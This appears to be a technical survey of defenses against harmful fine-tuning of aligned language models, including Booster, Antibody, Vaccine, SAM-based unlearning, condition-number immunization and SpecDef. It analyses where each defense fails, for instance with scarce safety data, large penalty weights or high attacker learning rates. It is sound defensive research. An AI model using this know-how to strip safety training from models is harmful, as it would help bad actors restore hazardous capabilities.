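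Strength alone can't explain the failure at α = 0.5, because a short step with a λα product of 2 gives a score of 5.2, while the longer step with a product of 2.5 gives 72.4. Huang and colleagues suggest that long steps make training unstable or no longer simulate a real harmful step. There may be a more specific cause. The update rule relies on the harmful gradients at the two ends of the simulated step being similar enough to largely cancel. If they have little in common, then with λ = 5 each update would include a harmful training step with five times the weight of the safety training.

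If this explanation is right, the local picture behind Booster holds for a distance of 0.1 but fails before 0.5, and a real attack can go much farther than that.

Too large a penalty weight λ probably causes a different failure, in which the penalty outweighs the alignment loss and the model becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that a large λ keeps the model from learning the safe answers properly. Accuracy on film reviews stays between 93.3% and 93.6% for λ = 0.1, 20, 50 and 100, so a provider who checked only accuracy would not notice that the defense had failed.

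### How much data does the defender need?

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples available for the simulated steps:

| Harmful examples in alignment | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 65.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Fifty examples are enough, which suggests that different harmful requests push the weights in similar directions, at least within one dataset. Otherwise, the defender would need far more examples. With 20 or fewer, the result is again worse than ordinary alignment, possibly because the model memorizes the few compliant answers. That would shrink their gradients, and so the penalty, without flattening the loss for other harmful requests.

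The last column shows a score of 4.0 with 5,000 harmful examples, the default number, but the default score elsewhere in the paper is 8.3. The accuracies also differ (93.46% and 93.23%), so the two scores seem to come from separate runs rather than a misprint. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. With 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions would rarely produce a gap this large, but a different random seed or an unreported change in the settings could. Similarly, setting α to 0 turns Booster into ordinary alignment, yet that run scored 31.8 instead of 33.7. Small differences in these tests, such as 4.7 against 8.3 for the two shorter steps, are therefore weak evidence for one setting over another. The jumps to 54 and above are much too large for this variation to matter.

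Booster still needs many examples of safe answers. With 500 instead of 5,000, its score in the default test was 26.6. *Antibody* reran Booster with fewer safe and harmful answers, reducing both together, and found the same trend. On mathematics data, the score was 9.1 with 4,972 pairs, 31.2 with 2,500 and 43.5 with 1,000. The last score is much worse than the 23.9 from ordinary alignment with the full set. If the number of passes stayed at 20, the smaller sets also meant fewer updates, so the worse scores may be due to less training as much as to less data.

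### Why does accuracy on the customer's task rise?

Across the five proportions of harmful data in the original film-review test, Booster's average accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of ordinary alignment. Nearly all of the gain comes from the run with no harmful data, where accuracy is 92.9% with Booster and 81.5% without it. In each of the other four runs, the two methods differ by less than a point. Booster is also much more accurate when the customer supplies only 500 examples (92.7% against 85.4%).

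Huang and colleagues conjecture that ordinary alignment overfits, so the model becomes so used to refusing that it refuses harmless requests too, and a small or clean dataset doesn't fully undo the habit. Their figures offer some support. Making 5% of the data harmful raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 81.5% to 91.7%, perhaps because compliant answers of any kind teach an overcautious model to respond. Vaccine and RepNoise also reached about 90% on clean data, so the benefit is not unique to Booster's penalty.

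Overfitting to refusals explains the mathematics results less well. In the rerun on Llama2-7B, harmful data did not help the ordinarily aligned model, whose accuracy fell from 12.2% on clean data to 10.5% when a quarter of the data was harmful. Booster's accuracy was higher in both cases, at 16.5% and 15.7%. On Qwen3-4B, Booster raised mathematics accuracy by a similar amount, from 65.5% to 70.8%, but made almost no difference on film reviews or news.

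Another possible cause is damage to the model's general ability to write. Ordinary alignment raises the loss on compliant answers far more than Booster does. Much of their text is ordinary prose, so making them so unlikely could also impair other long answers. This would affect mathematics problems, which require several sentences of working, more than film reviews, which need only a one-word label. None of the three papers tests this idea.

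### Time, memory and tuning

On Llama2-7B, Booster takes 1.86 hours for alignment and uses 57.9 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Of the two other alignment-stage defenses, RepNoise takes more time and memory, at 2.69 hours and 72.5 gigabytes, and protected much less in the default test. Vaccine takes less of both, at 1.06 hours and 50.5 gigabytes.

Choosing α and λ may take more compute than a single alignment run, because each combination needs its own run, followed by test attacks to see whether the model still refuses. A provider has to choose one pair before knowing what customers will upload, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values differ between tasks. They used the same pair for every task in their comparison, so the results above do not depend on tuning for each customer.

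Booster seems to reduce general ability only slightly. Before any customer fine-tuning, Gemma2-9B solved 13.8% of the mathematics problems after ordinary alignment, 13.4% after Booster and 9.5% after Vaccine.

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can add a second defense, such as Lisa, at that stage. On mathematics data that was 5% to 20% harmful, adding Lisa to Booster lowered Llama2-7B's average harmful score from 11.5 to 1.9. It also lowered accuracy from 18.1% to 13.8%, which erased much of Booster's gain on the customer's task. Lisa alone had a harmful score of 10.4 and an accuracy of 12.0%. On Gemma2-9B, adding Lisa to Booster lowered the harmful score from 2.3 to 1.1 and raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.1%.

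## What changes when the penalty is treated as a measure of flatness?

Huang and colleagues present Booster's penalty as the effect of one simulated attack. The penalty also estimates how far the harmful loss can fall near the current weights, which is that loss's downward sharpness. Researchers who read the penalty this way can borrow theory and other algorithms from existing work on reducing sharpness in ordinary training.

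### Training against the worst nearby weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the relative of Booster's penalty mentioned earlier, solves the following problem for a loss L and a radius ρ:

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) ]

Here δ is a change to the weights, and the inner maximum picks the change that raises the loss most. Finding that change exactly would take too much computation, so SAM treats the loss as linear within the radius. The worst change is then a step of length ρ along the gradient, δ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖. Each update takes this step temporarily, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAM's objective is approximately L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖ for a small radius.

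A developer can apply the flatness penalty to either the alignment loss or the harmful loss. Penalizing rises in the alignment loss keeps it low throughout the neighborhood, so the model should still refuse after any small change to its weights. This requires only harmful requests with safe answers, and in principle it covers harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful. For the harmful loss, the developer penalizes the largest fall within the radius instead of the largest rise, because a fall means the model is becoming more harmful. Measuring that fall requires compliant answers to harmful requests.

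The two-weight model from the first section shows how much these aims can differ. Its alignment loss is the squared distance from (1, 10). At a distance d from that point, the highest alignment loss within a radius ρ is (d + ρ)², which is lowest when d is zero. Applying SAM to the alignment loss therefore leaves the model at (1, 10), where a harmful step of length 0.1 still cuts the harmful loss by 0.96. Penalizing the fall in the harmful loss moves the model away from that point. In a real network, many weight settings fit the safe answers about equally well, so SAM has more possible solutions, but its objective does not include the harmful loss.

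### Antibody's definition of sharpness

*Antibody* works on the harmful loss. It defines sharpness as

S(w) = h(w) − min h(v), taken over all weights v with ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ

and looks for the weights with the lowest alignment loss among those where S is smallest.

In theory, this definition improves on Booster's one-step drop in two ways. First, it covers shorter steps too. In the earlier example with a slope of 2 and a curvature of 30, the one-step drop is 0.05, but S is 0.067, the largest drop within the radius. Second, S can't be negative, because the neighborhood includes w itself.

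The second improvement would be an exact gradient. Booster treats its simulated step as a constant, which drops a term from the gradient. With an exact search for the lowest point within the radius, that term would be zero. Moving w also moves the lowest point, but because the loss there is already minimal within the radius, a small shift in the point's position has no first-order effect on the loss. The gradient of S would therefore be exactly g − g̃, with g̃ measured at the lowest point.

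In practice, Antibody approximates the search with one normalized gradient step of length 0.1, the same step Booster takes. This approximation removes both improvements, and Antibody then computes the same difference g − g̃ as Booster.

### A penalty weight that adapts

What does change is the weight on that difference. Write s for g − g̃. At each update, Antibody looks for the direction d that is closest to the alignment gradient ∇f while still reducing sharpness by a required amount a, which means s·d ≥ a. The solution is

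d = ∇f + λs, where λ = max{0, (a − s·∇f)/‖s‖²}

With a constant λ, this is Booster's update. The experiments set a to 5‖s‖², so the formula becomes λ = max{0, 5 − s·∇f/‖s‖²}. When the alignment gradient neither helps nor hinders the reduction in sharpness, λ is 5, which is also Huang and colleagues' default. Otherwise it adjusts, as in these made-up cases with s = (1, 0):

| ∇f | Adaptive λ | d with adaptive λ | d with λ = 5 |
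|---|---|---|---|
| (−7, 3) | 12 | (5, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| (1, 3) | 4 | (5, 3) | (6, 3) |
| (6, 3) | 0 | (6, 3) | (11, 3) |

In the first case, learning the safe answers would make the harmful loss sharper, and a constant weight of 5 is too weak to prevent this. The adaptive weight rises to 12 and keeps the first component at 5. In the last case, ordinary alignment already reduces sharpness enough, so the penalty switches off. The guarantee holds only for small learning rates, and each update estimates s from a single batch.

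*Antibody* gives conflicting evidence on whether the adaptive weight helps. It reports that adding the weight to Booster consistently lowered harmful scores, for example from 15.9 to 9.0 after fine-tuning on news data. But when it tested components separately on mathematics data, alignment with the adaptive penalty alone had a harmful score of 13.0, while Booster scored 9.1 in the same setting. The paper describes "Booster with an adaptive weight" and "alignment with the adaptive penalty alone" as the same method, so either the settings differed or the results vary a good deal between runs.

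### How much of Antibody's protection comes before release?

Antibody also changes the fine-tuning stage. For every example in a batch, the provider compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a generic refusal:

r = log [p(answer | request) / p(refusal | request)]

A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much each example counts in the update. If a batch had two examples with scores of 2 and −2, the first would get 98% of the weight and the second 2%. An aligned model usually finds a refusal more likely than a compliant answer to a harmful request, so harmful examples get small weights.

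Antibody's last component, part of the alignment stage, trains the model to give generic refusals after the simulated harmful step has shifted its weights. This is meant to keep the scores of harmful examples low even after some harmful training has taken effect.

The component test adds these parts one at a time. It uses Llama2-7B and mathematics data that is 20% harmful.

| Defense | Harmful score | Accuracy |
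|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive sharpness penalty | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Penalty and reweighting | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| Penalty, reweighting and refusal term | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Booster, for comparison | 9.1 | 16.3 |

The penalty accounts for nearly half the total reduction in harmful score, but Booster already reduces the score by more than the penalty does. The advantage over Booster comes from the other two parts, the reweighting and the refusal term, and the refusal term seems to depend on the reweighting. Adding the refusal term to Booster without reweighting lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 customer examples but raised it from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500.

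Since Antibody acts at both stages, Booster combined with Lisa is a fairer comparison than Booster alone. Averaged over film reviews, news and mathematics, the harmful scores are close:

| Model | Booster | Booster with Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 13.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 23.3 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Antibody's clearest advantage over that pair is its average accuracy on Llama2-7B, 65.2% against 62.6%. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, its harmful score of 24.2 is better than Booster's 36.9 but worse than the 11.4 from Lisa alone, although each figure comes from a single run.

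Antibody resists harmful fine-tuning better than Booster when safety data is scarce. With 1,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers instead of 4,972, its harmful score on mathematics was 8.4, compared with 43.5 for Booster. Antibody also kept the harmful score below 10 when the provider made 100 passes over the customer's data, but its protection weakened once the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default. Reweighting lengthens each fine-tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, so Antibody loses some of the efficiency of acting only before release.

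The reweighting does not protect published weights. That leaves the sharpness penalty and the refusal term, neither of which has reliably outperformed Booster at larger attack sizes.

### Vaccine: keeping refusals under shifted representations

Vaccine applies the worst-case idea to the alignment loss, but instead of the model's weights, it shifts the hidden representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It builds on the observation that harmful fine-tuning changes the representations of harmful requests. Vaccine calls this change harmful embedding drift.

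Akram and colleagues, who used Vaccine in a hybrid defense, describe the calculation. Let e be the output of one attention module, the part of a layer that combines information from different positions in the text. Vaccine computes the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to e, scales it to a fixed length ρ and adds it:

ẽ = e + ρ∇ₑf/‖∇ₑf‖

The model then processes the same request with ẽ in place of e, and the update lowers the alignment loss under this shift. Each update takes two passes over the safety data, one to find the shift and one to train the model under it. The data is easier to collect because the procedure uses no compliant answers. However, the shift that most harms refusal on the safety data may differ from the one harmful fine-tuning produces.

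The evidence for Vaccine is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues found that, with mathematics data that was 10% harmful, it cut Llama2-7B's harmful score from 23.2 to 10.5 and Qwen2-7B's from 37.9 to 10.2. In *Antibody*'s tests with 20% harmful data, Vaccine made almost no difference for Llama2-7B on mathematics (23.6 against 23.9) and did worse than ordinary alignment on film reviews (44.2 against 36.3). It also did worse on all three tasks with Gemma2-9B.

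The larger share of harmful data may explain some of this. Another possible cause is that the later tests merged Vaccine's alignment adapter into the model and trained a new adapter on the customer's data. A new adapter can move the model in directions that the old one couldn't. If that is the cause, Vaccine's protection depends on details of the fine-tuning setup that a defender may not control.

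### Unlearning with SAM

The most direct tests of SAM itself come from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Training degrades the model's performance on a forget set, such as texts on dangerous biology, while preserving its performance on a retain set of ordinary text. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few texts from the forget set to restore the knowledge.

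Fan and colleagues apply SAM to the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten. They assume that the attacker minimizes the exact opposite of this loss. In that case, the worst change to the weights is a simulated relearning step, much like Booster's harmful step. If h is the attacker's loss, the forget loss is −h, and its worst value within the radius is

−min h(v) = −h(w) + S(w)

Minimizing the penalty raises the attacker's loss and reduces its sharpness at the same time. The two uses of SAM therefore coincide in this version of unlearning, although they can diverge when a model learns to refuse. Antibody, by contrast, penalizes only the sharpness and relies on the alignment loss to keep the harmful loss high.

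The main experiments use Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The basic unlearning method is negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget texts as examples of what the model should not produce. Fan and colleagues tried other ways of smoothing the loss: averaging it over random changes to the weights, penalizing its gradient or curvature directly, and averaging the weights from several points in training. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, where lower is better for the defender.

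| Method | No attack | 20 texts, 1 pass | 60 texts, 1 pass | 20 texts, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO with random changes | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

Every form of smoothing slows relearning, and SAM slows it most. The gap between SAM and the gradient penalty is surprising because the two objectives match when the radius is small. Either their difference at larger distances matters, or one method had better settings.

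The last two columns both involve 60 text presentations. Plain NPO ends at 63% either way. With SAM, accuracy reaches 55% after 60 different texts but only 41% after three passes over the same 20. SAM's benefit is therefore much larger against an attacker who has little data.

SAM also helped against training on news, mathematics and film reviews, none of which contain the forgotten knowledge, as one would expect if it protects against weight changes in many directions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across academic subjects, was slightly lower with SAM (42%) than without it (44%).

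The benefit depended on which weights the simulated change included. RMU, another unlearning method, updates only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model. After three passes over 20 texts, adding SAM to RMU lowered accuracy from 64% to 59%, a much smaller gain than with NPO. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to simulating changes in only those three layers when an attacker can change all 32. Extending the simulated change to layers 1 to 7 made RMU more robust.

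The radius also has to be chosen carefully. In a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, a radius of 0.001 brought little benefit, and a radius of 0.1 lowered the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep, from about 35 to 24. Fan and colleagues settled on 0.01. Even at that radius, the model recovered much of the text after relearning. Its score for reproducing passages word for word rose from 0 to 58, compared with 68 without SAM.

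### Why did a later test find so little benefit?

Rosati and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a range of learning rates. They counted the training steps an attacker needed to pass 60% accuracy on the same WMDP biology questions, rather than measuring accuracy after a fixed attack. The table gives the average of three runs and, where they report it, the spread between them.

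| Learning rate | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Not reached in 510 steps | Not reached in 510 steps |
| 0.000005 | 66 ± 11 | 73 ± 11 |
| 0.000008 | 46 ± 11 | 46 ± 5 |
| 0.00001 | 40 | 43 ± 5 |
| 0.00003 | 46 ± 25 | 63 ± 11 |

SAM makes no clear difference at most of these learning rates. Judging by the averages, Rosati and colleagues probably checked accuracy every ten steps. If so, the difference between 40 and 43 means that one of the three runs passed the target one check later. The gap is larger at the highest rate, but the results also vary more between runs.

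The two tests may disagree less than they seem to. In Fan and colleagues' results, NPO reached 43% after 20 texts. The model with SAM reached 30% after 20 texts and 50% after 40, so it would have reached 43% after roughly 33. At that point, SAM had delayed the attacker by about 13 texts, or about three steps if a training batch held four texts. A delay that short looks large when a brief attack is stopped while the learning curve is still steep, but it barely changes the number of steps needed to reach a fixed target. The delay did grow later in the attack, since 60 texts were not enough to bring the SAM model to 60%.

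The size of the attacker's steps also matters. With Adam, an attacker who trains all 8 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.00001 covers a distance of about 0.9 in the first step, about 90 times Fan and colleagues' radius of 0.01. SAM can't directly protect against changes of that size, although the smoother region may extend beyond the radius used in training. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the first step is a tenth as long, so SAM should matter more. The sweep gives some support for this. After 510 steps at that rate, accuracy reached 45.6% with SAM and 50.6% without, with spreads of only 1.4 and 2.2 points.

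Differences in model and settings could explain the rest. Fan and colleagues tuned their settings on Zephyr, and a radius that suits one model may be too small for another. They also varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it, whereas Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate.

Theory also gives reason for caution. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analyzed a two-layer image classifier that unlearns by raising its loss on the forget set. In ordinary training, SAM helps a network avoid memorizing noise, the features of an example that have nothing to do with its label. Tang and Khanna proved that SAM keeps this advantage on the retained data but loses it on the forget set, where it fits noise about as much as ordinary gradient descent does. SAM still improved several unlearning methods in their image experiments, but their best results came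 from Sharp MinMax, which splits the model in two, trains one part on the retained data with SAM, and deliberately increases sharpness on the forget set in the other. Those experiments measured how completely the model forgot, not how well it resisted relearning, so they do not settle which kind of landscape slows an attacker.

### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine works on the alignment loss and Booster on the harmful loss, so a developer can use both at once. Huang and colleagues write the combined objective as

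min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f_ε(w) + λ(h(w) − h(w − αu)) ]

where f_ε is the alignment loss after a shift ε in the hidden representations. The shift appears only in the first term, so the worst ε is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each update needs four gradients: two on the safety data and two on the harmful data.

Akram and colleagues tested this combination under the name VaccineBooster. They aligned Llama-2-7B with each defense, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples with no legitimate data mixed in, and gave it ten harmful prompts. They measured the refusal rate, which is the share of answers that contain an explicit refusal, and the moderation score, which uses OpenAI's moderation service to rate how harmful the text is on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance if it stops refusing but writes something vague or useless.

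| Defense | Refusal rate after attack | Moderation score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

All three models had refused every prompt before the attack. Akram and colleagues see a possible trade-off between shifting the representations, which makes the content safer, and Booster's penalty, which preserves refusals. They propose that the representations determine which words the model chooses, while lower sensitivity to harmful updates preserves the learned habit of refusing, including its wording.

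The first half of this claim has some support. As the strength of the representation shift rose from 0.5 to 4, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily. The evidence for the second half is much weaker. Changing Booster's penalty weight by a factor of a thousand kept the refusal rate between 30% and 40%, a difference of one answer. A second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings produced four refusals instead of two, and the difference between five refusals and two is not statistically significant.

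Another reason for doubt is that Akram and colleagues' main comparison uses a penalty weight of 0.001, which is 5,000 times smaller than Huang and colleagues' default. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Booster lost much of its benefit even at a weight of 0.1. The model labeled "Booster alone" may therefore differ little from an ordinarily aligned model, but Akram and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

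## Can a harmful task be made slow to learn by distorting curvature?

Booster and Antibody are meant to give the harmful loss a gentle slope around the released weights. Other defenses leave the slope alone and distort the curvature. Some make the surface curve far more in certain directions than in others, while others raise its maximum curvature so high that ordinary training steps overshoot. Gradient descent works poorly on both kinds of surface, and optimization theory partly predicts how poorly.

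### What the condition number says about speed

Suppose a loss curves upward in every direction, with a curvature of at least σ_min and at most σ_max. Such a loss is strongly convex and has a single lowest point, w*. With a suitable constant learning rate, gradient descent then satisfies

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where wₜ is the position after t steps and κ = σ_max/σ_min is the condition number. As in the two-weight model, the most curved direction limits the learning rate and the least curved one then sets the pace.

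| Condition number κ | Bound after 100 steps, as a share of the starting value | Steps for the bound to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00003 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 693 |

The formula gives an upper bound on the remaining distance, and the true distance may be much smaller. A small condition number therefore guarantees fast training, but a large one does not guarantee slow training, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

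### Making one task harder and another easier

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this bound to define an "immunized" model. They consider an attacker who uses linear probing, which means keeping a pretrained feature extractor fixed and training only a linear layer on top of it. In their theory the extractor is a square matrix θ, and the attacker minimizes the squared error. The Hessian of the attacker's loss is then

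H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

and each row of X is one input from the attacker's dataset. The matrix K describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The harmful dataset has its own matrix, K_H, and the legitimate dataset has another, K_P. A model is immunized if it meets three conditions:

1. The harmful task has a much larger condition number with the extractor than it would have on the raw inputs.
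2. The legitimate task has a condition number no larger than it would have on the raw inputs.
3. The model can still do the legitimate task about as well as before.

In the linear case, any invertible θ meets the third condition exactly, because the layer on top can undo it. The model can still compute the same functions, and only the curvature changes.

Suppose there are two input features, and K_H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal while K_P has 1 and 4. Both condition numbers start at 4. An extractor that doubles the first feature changes the diagonal of the harmful Hessian to 16 and 1, and that of the legitimate one to 4 and 4. The harmful task's condition number rises to 16, while the legitimate task's falls to 1, so a single step of the right size now solves the legitimate task.

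The method relies on the two datasets varying in different directions. If K_H and K_P were identical, the two Hessians would be identical for every θ. Zheng and colleagues conclude that when the two datasets have the same principal directions, ranked in the same order of size, no extractor can maximize one condition number while minimizing the other. Some gain is still possible. If K_H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and K_P has 9 and 1, dividing the first feature by 9 raises the harmful condition number from 4 to about 20 and leaves the legitimate one at 9. But dividing it by 3 instead lowers the legitimate condition number to 1 and the harmful one to 2.25.

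The formula for H also contains the inputs but not the answers. Two tasks with the same inputs and different answers therefore have the same curvature, so in this linear setting no extractor could make it harder to learn to answer a harmful request with a recipe than with a refusal. This limit does not strictly apply to language models, because each word of an answer becomes an input for predicting the next one. Still, harmful and harmless texts share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so their principal directions probably overlap substantially.

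To find a suitable extractor, Zheng and colleagues add two terms to the legitimate training loss. For a matrix S with singular values σᵢ, the terms are

R_well(S) = ½ (σ_max² − mean of σᵢ²)

R_ill(S) = 1 / [½ (mean of σᵢ² − σ_min²)]

R_well is zero when all the singular values are equal, so minimizing it for the legitimate Hessian improves that task's conditioning. R_ill shrinks as the singular values spread apart, from 0.27 for values of 4 and 1 to 0.04 for values of 10 and 1, so minimizing it for the harmful Hessian worsens that task's conditioning.

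Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough update on either term alone moves the condition number in the intended direction, provided that the largest singular value (for R_well) or the smallest (for R_ill) is unique. They acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold once training combines both terms with the ordinary loss, so a developer has to balance the three by trial and error.

### From house prices to image classifiers

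Their measure of success, the relative immunization ratio, is the factor by which the harmful task's condition number grows, divided by the factor by which the legitimate task's condition number grows. In their first experiment, the model received 79 facts about each house. The legitimate task was to predict the lot size, and the "harmful" task was to predict the sale price.

| Method | Harmful condition number multiplied by | Legitimate condition number multiplied by | Ratio |
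|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA, an earlier method that simulates the attacker's training | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimizing the condition numbers directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| R_ill and R_well together | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

R_ill alone made both tasks much harder, which is why the method needs a second term. A high ratio can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Direct optimization reached a ratio of 92.6 almost entirely by making the legitimate task easier, and it barely made the harmful task harder. With both terms, the harmful task's condition number grew about 19-fold and the legitimate task's shrank about 19-fold.

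On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Zheng and colleagues treated recognizing one digit as the legitimate task and recognizing another as the harmful one. Their method achieved a ratio well above 1 for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, with an average of 70.0. Direct optimization had a similar average but failed on 32 pairs.

The next experiments used ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer for images. Both are deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The harmful task was to identify a car's model (Stanford Cars) or the country where a photograph was taken (Country211). The theory no longer applies strictly, because their feature extractors are not linear.

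| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number multiplied by | Ratio | ImageNet accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 3.5 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 8.7 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 34.5 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 41.3 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

On ResNet18 the defense lowered accuracy by three to six points and made the harmful task only two or three times worse conditioned. The results on ViT were much better on both measures. The condition numbers are approximate because memory limits forced the researchers to estimate them from groups of 100 images. But they were consistent with a direct test in which the researchers trained a linear layer to recognize cars, and accuracy rose more slowly on the immunized networks than on any of the alternatives.

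All these attackers kept the extractor fixed. Fine-tuning a language model, even with LoRA, changes its internal layers and therefore changes the curvature during training. Nguyen and colleagues also say that this work offers no efficient way to estimate the condition number of a large language model. They added their own approximate condition-number term to the ordinary alignment of Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on mathematics data that was 20% harmful. The term reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning only from 23.9 to 20.1.

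### Why does high curvature force a small learning rate?

Spectral deformation (SpecDef) targets the largest curvature of the loss, regardless of the smallest, and does not try to separate harmful tasks from legitimate ones. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, described an early version as a lock on training for any task. The 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues develops the theory and tests the method on larger models.

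In the two-weight model, a curvature of 10 made training overshoot and diverge at any learning rate above 0.2. The learning rate limit for a curvature of c is 2/c, so raising the curvature by a factor of a million lowers the limit by the same factor.

Learning rates also have a practical minimum, below which updates are too small to have much effect. Rosati and colleagues trained an undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights on hazardous biology questions. Training did not reach its target within 510 steps at learning rates below 0.000001, and it became unstable above 0.00003. SpecDef is meant to push the highest stable rate below the practical minimum, so that no workable rate remains.

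The theory also gives upper bounds on the number of training steps needed. Let L be an upper limit on the curvature and D the distance to a solution. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce the gradient's length to ε within (LD)²/ε² steps. For a convex loss, Nesterov's accelerated method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about √(2LD²/ε) steps, and its guarantee is the best possible for methods that use only gradients. If L grows 10,000-fold, the first bound grows 100 million-fold and the second 100-fold. Like the bound on κ, these are for the worst case, and actual training may need far fewer steps.

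Rosati and colleagues considered and rejected two other ways to slow an attacker. The first was to trap the model in a poor local minimum, but such minima seem to be rare in large networks and are very hard to find. The second was to move the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for many tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance had failed.

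### How can curvature grow while the outputs stay the same?

A model with two weights might multiply its input first by v = 3 and then by c = 1. Changing v to 3,000 and c to 0.001 leaves the output at three times the input, but it increases the curvature of the loss. For an input of 1 and a loss of ½(cv − y)², where y is the correct answer, the largest curvature at a perfect fit is c² + v². The change raises this from 10 to about 9 million, which lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.2 to about 0.0000002.

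SpecDef does the same with matrices, using the singular value decomposition. This writes any weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which stretch or shrink. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a few weight matrices. In the main language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues picked five at random.
2. Decompose each one into UΣVᵀ.
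3. Multiply its largest singular values, 25 by default, by a large number α. This gives a new diagonal matrix Σ̃ and a new weight matrix W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ.
4. Insert an extra linear layer, C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after W̃. It shrinks the stretched directions by the same factor, so CW̃ = W.

The outputs are the same apart from rounding errors. The procedure needs no harmful examples and no training, and modifying ten layers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds.

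Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of the Hessian is at least the inflated singular value multiplied by several factors. These factors depend on the neighboring layers and on how well their main directions line up with those of the inflated matrix. If the directions line up badly, even a large singular value guarantees little or no curvature, so SpecDef inflates many singular values in several layers to make high curvature more likely. In small test networks, both the measured curvature and the number of training steps rose with the size of the inflated singular value.

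SpecDef hardly changes ordinary performance. With multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and 1 billion, scores on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, rose or fell by at most one point. But the extra layers make the model larger. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights, the model grew to 876 million weights.

### Training the locked language models

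Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, updating all its weights with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They stopped a run when a classifier judged more than 60% of the answers harmful, or when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They call the doubling "divergence" and count it as a success for the defense because an attacker wants a working model.

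The table gives the average number of steps before a run stopped and how many of the three runs diverged. Checks took place every ten steps, so a 10 means every run stopped at the first check.

| Learning rate | Unmodified | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293, none | 33, some | 13, some | 10, all |
| 0.000005 | 96, none | 13, some | 10, some | 10, all |
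| 0.00001 | 63, none | 13, some | 10, some | 10, all |
| 0.00003 | 40, none | 10, some | 10, all | 10, all |

With a multiplier of 1 million, every run broke down at the first check, and the classifier flagged less than 5% of the answers. The smaller multipliers are more worrying because, in every setting marked "some" in the table, at least one run passed the 60% mark without diverging, and did so sooner than the unmodified model. At the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model needed 293 steps, while the runs with α = 10,000 stopped after an average of 13.

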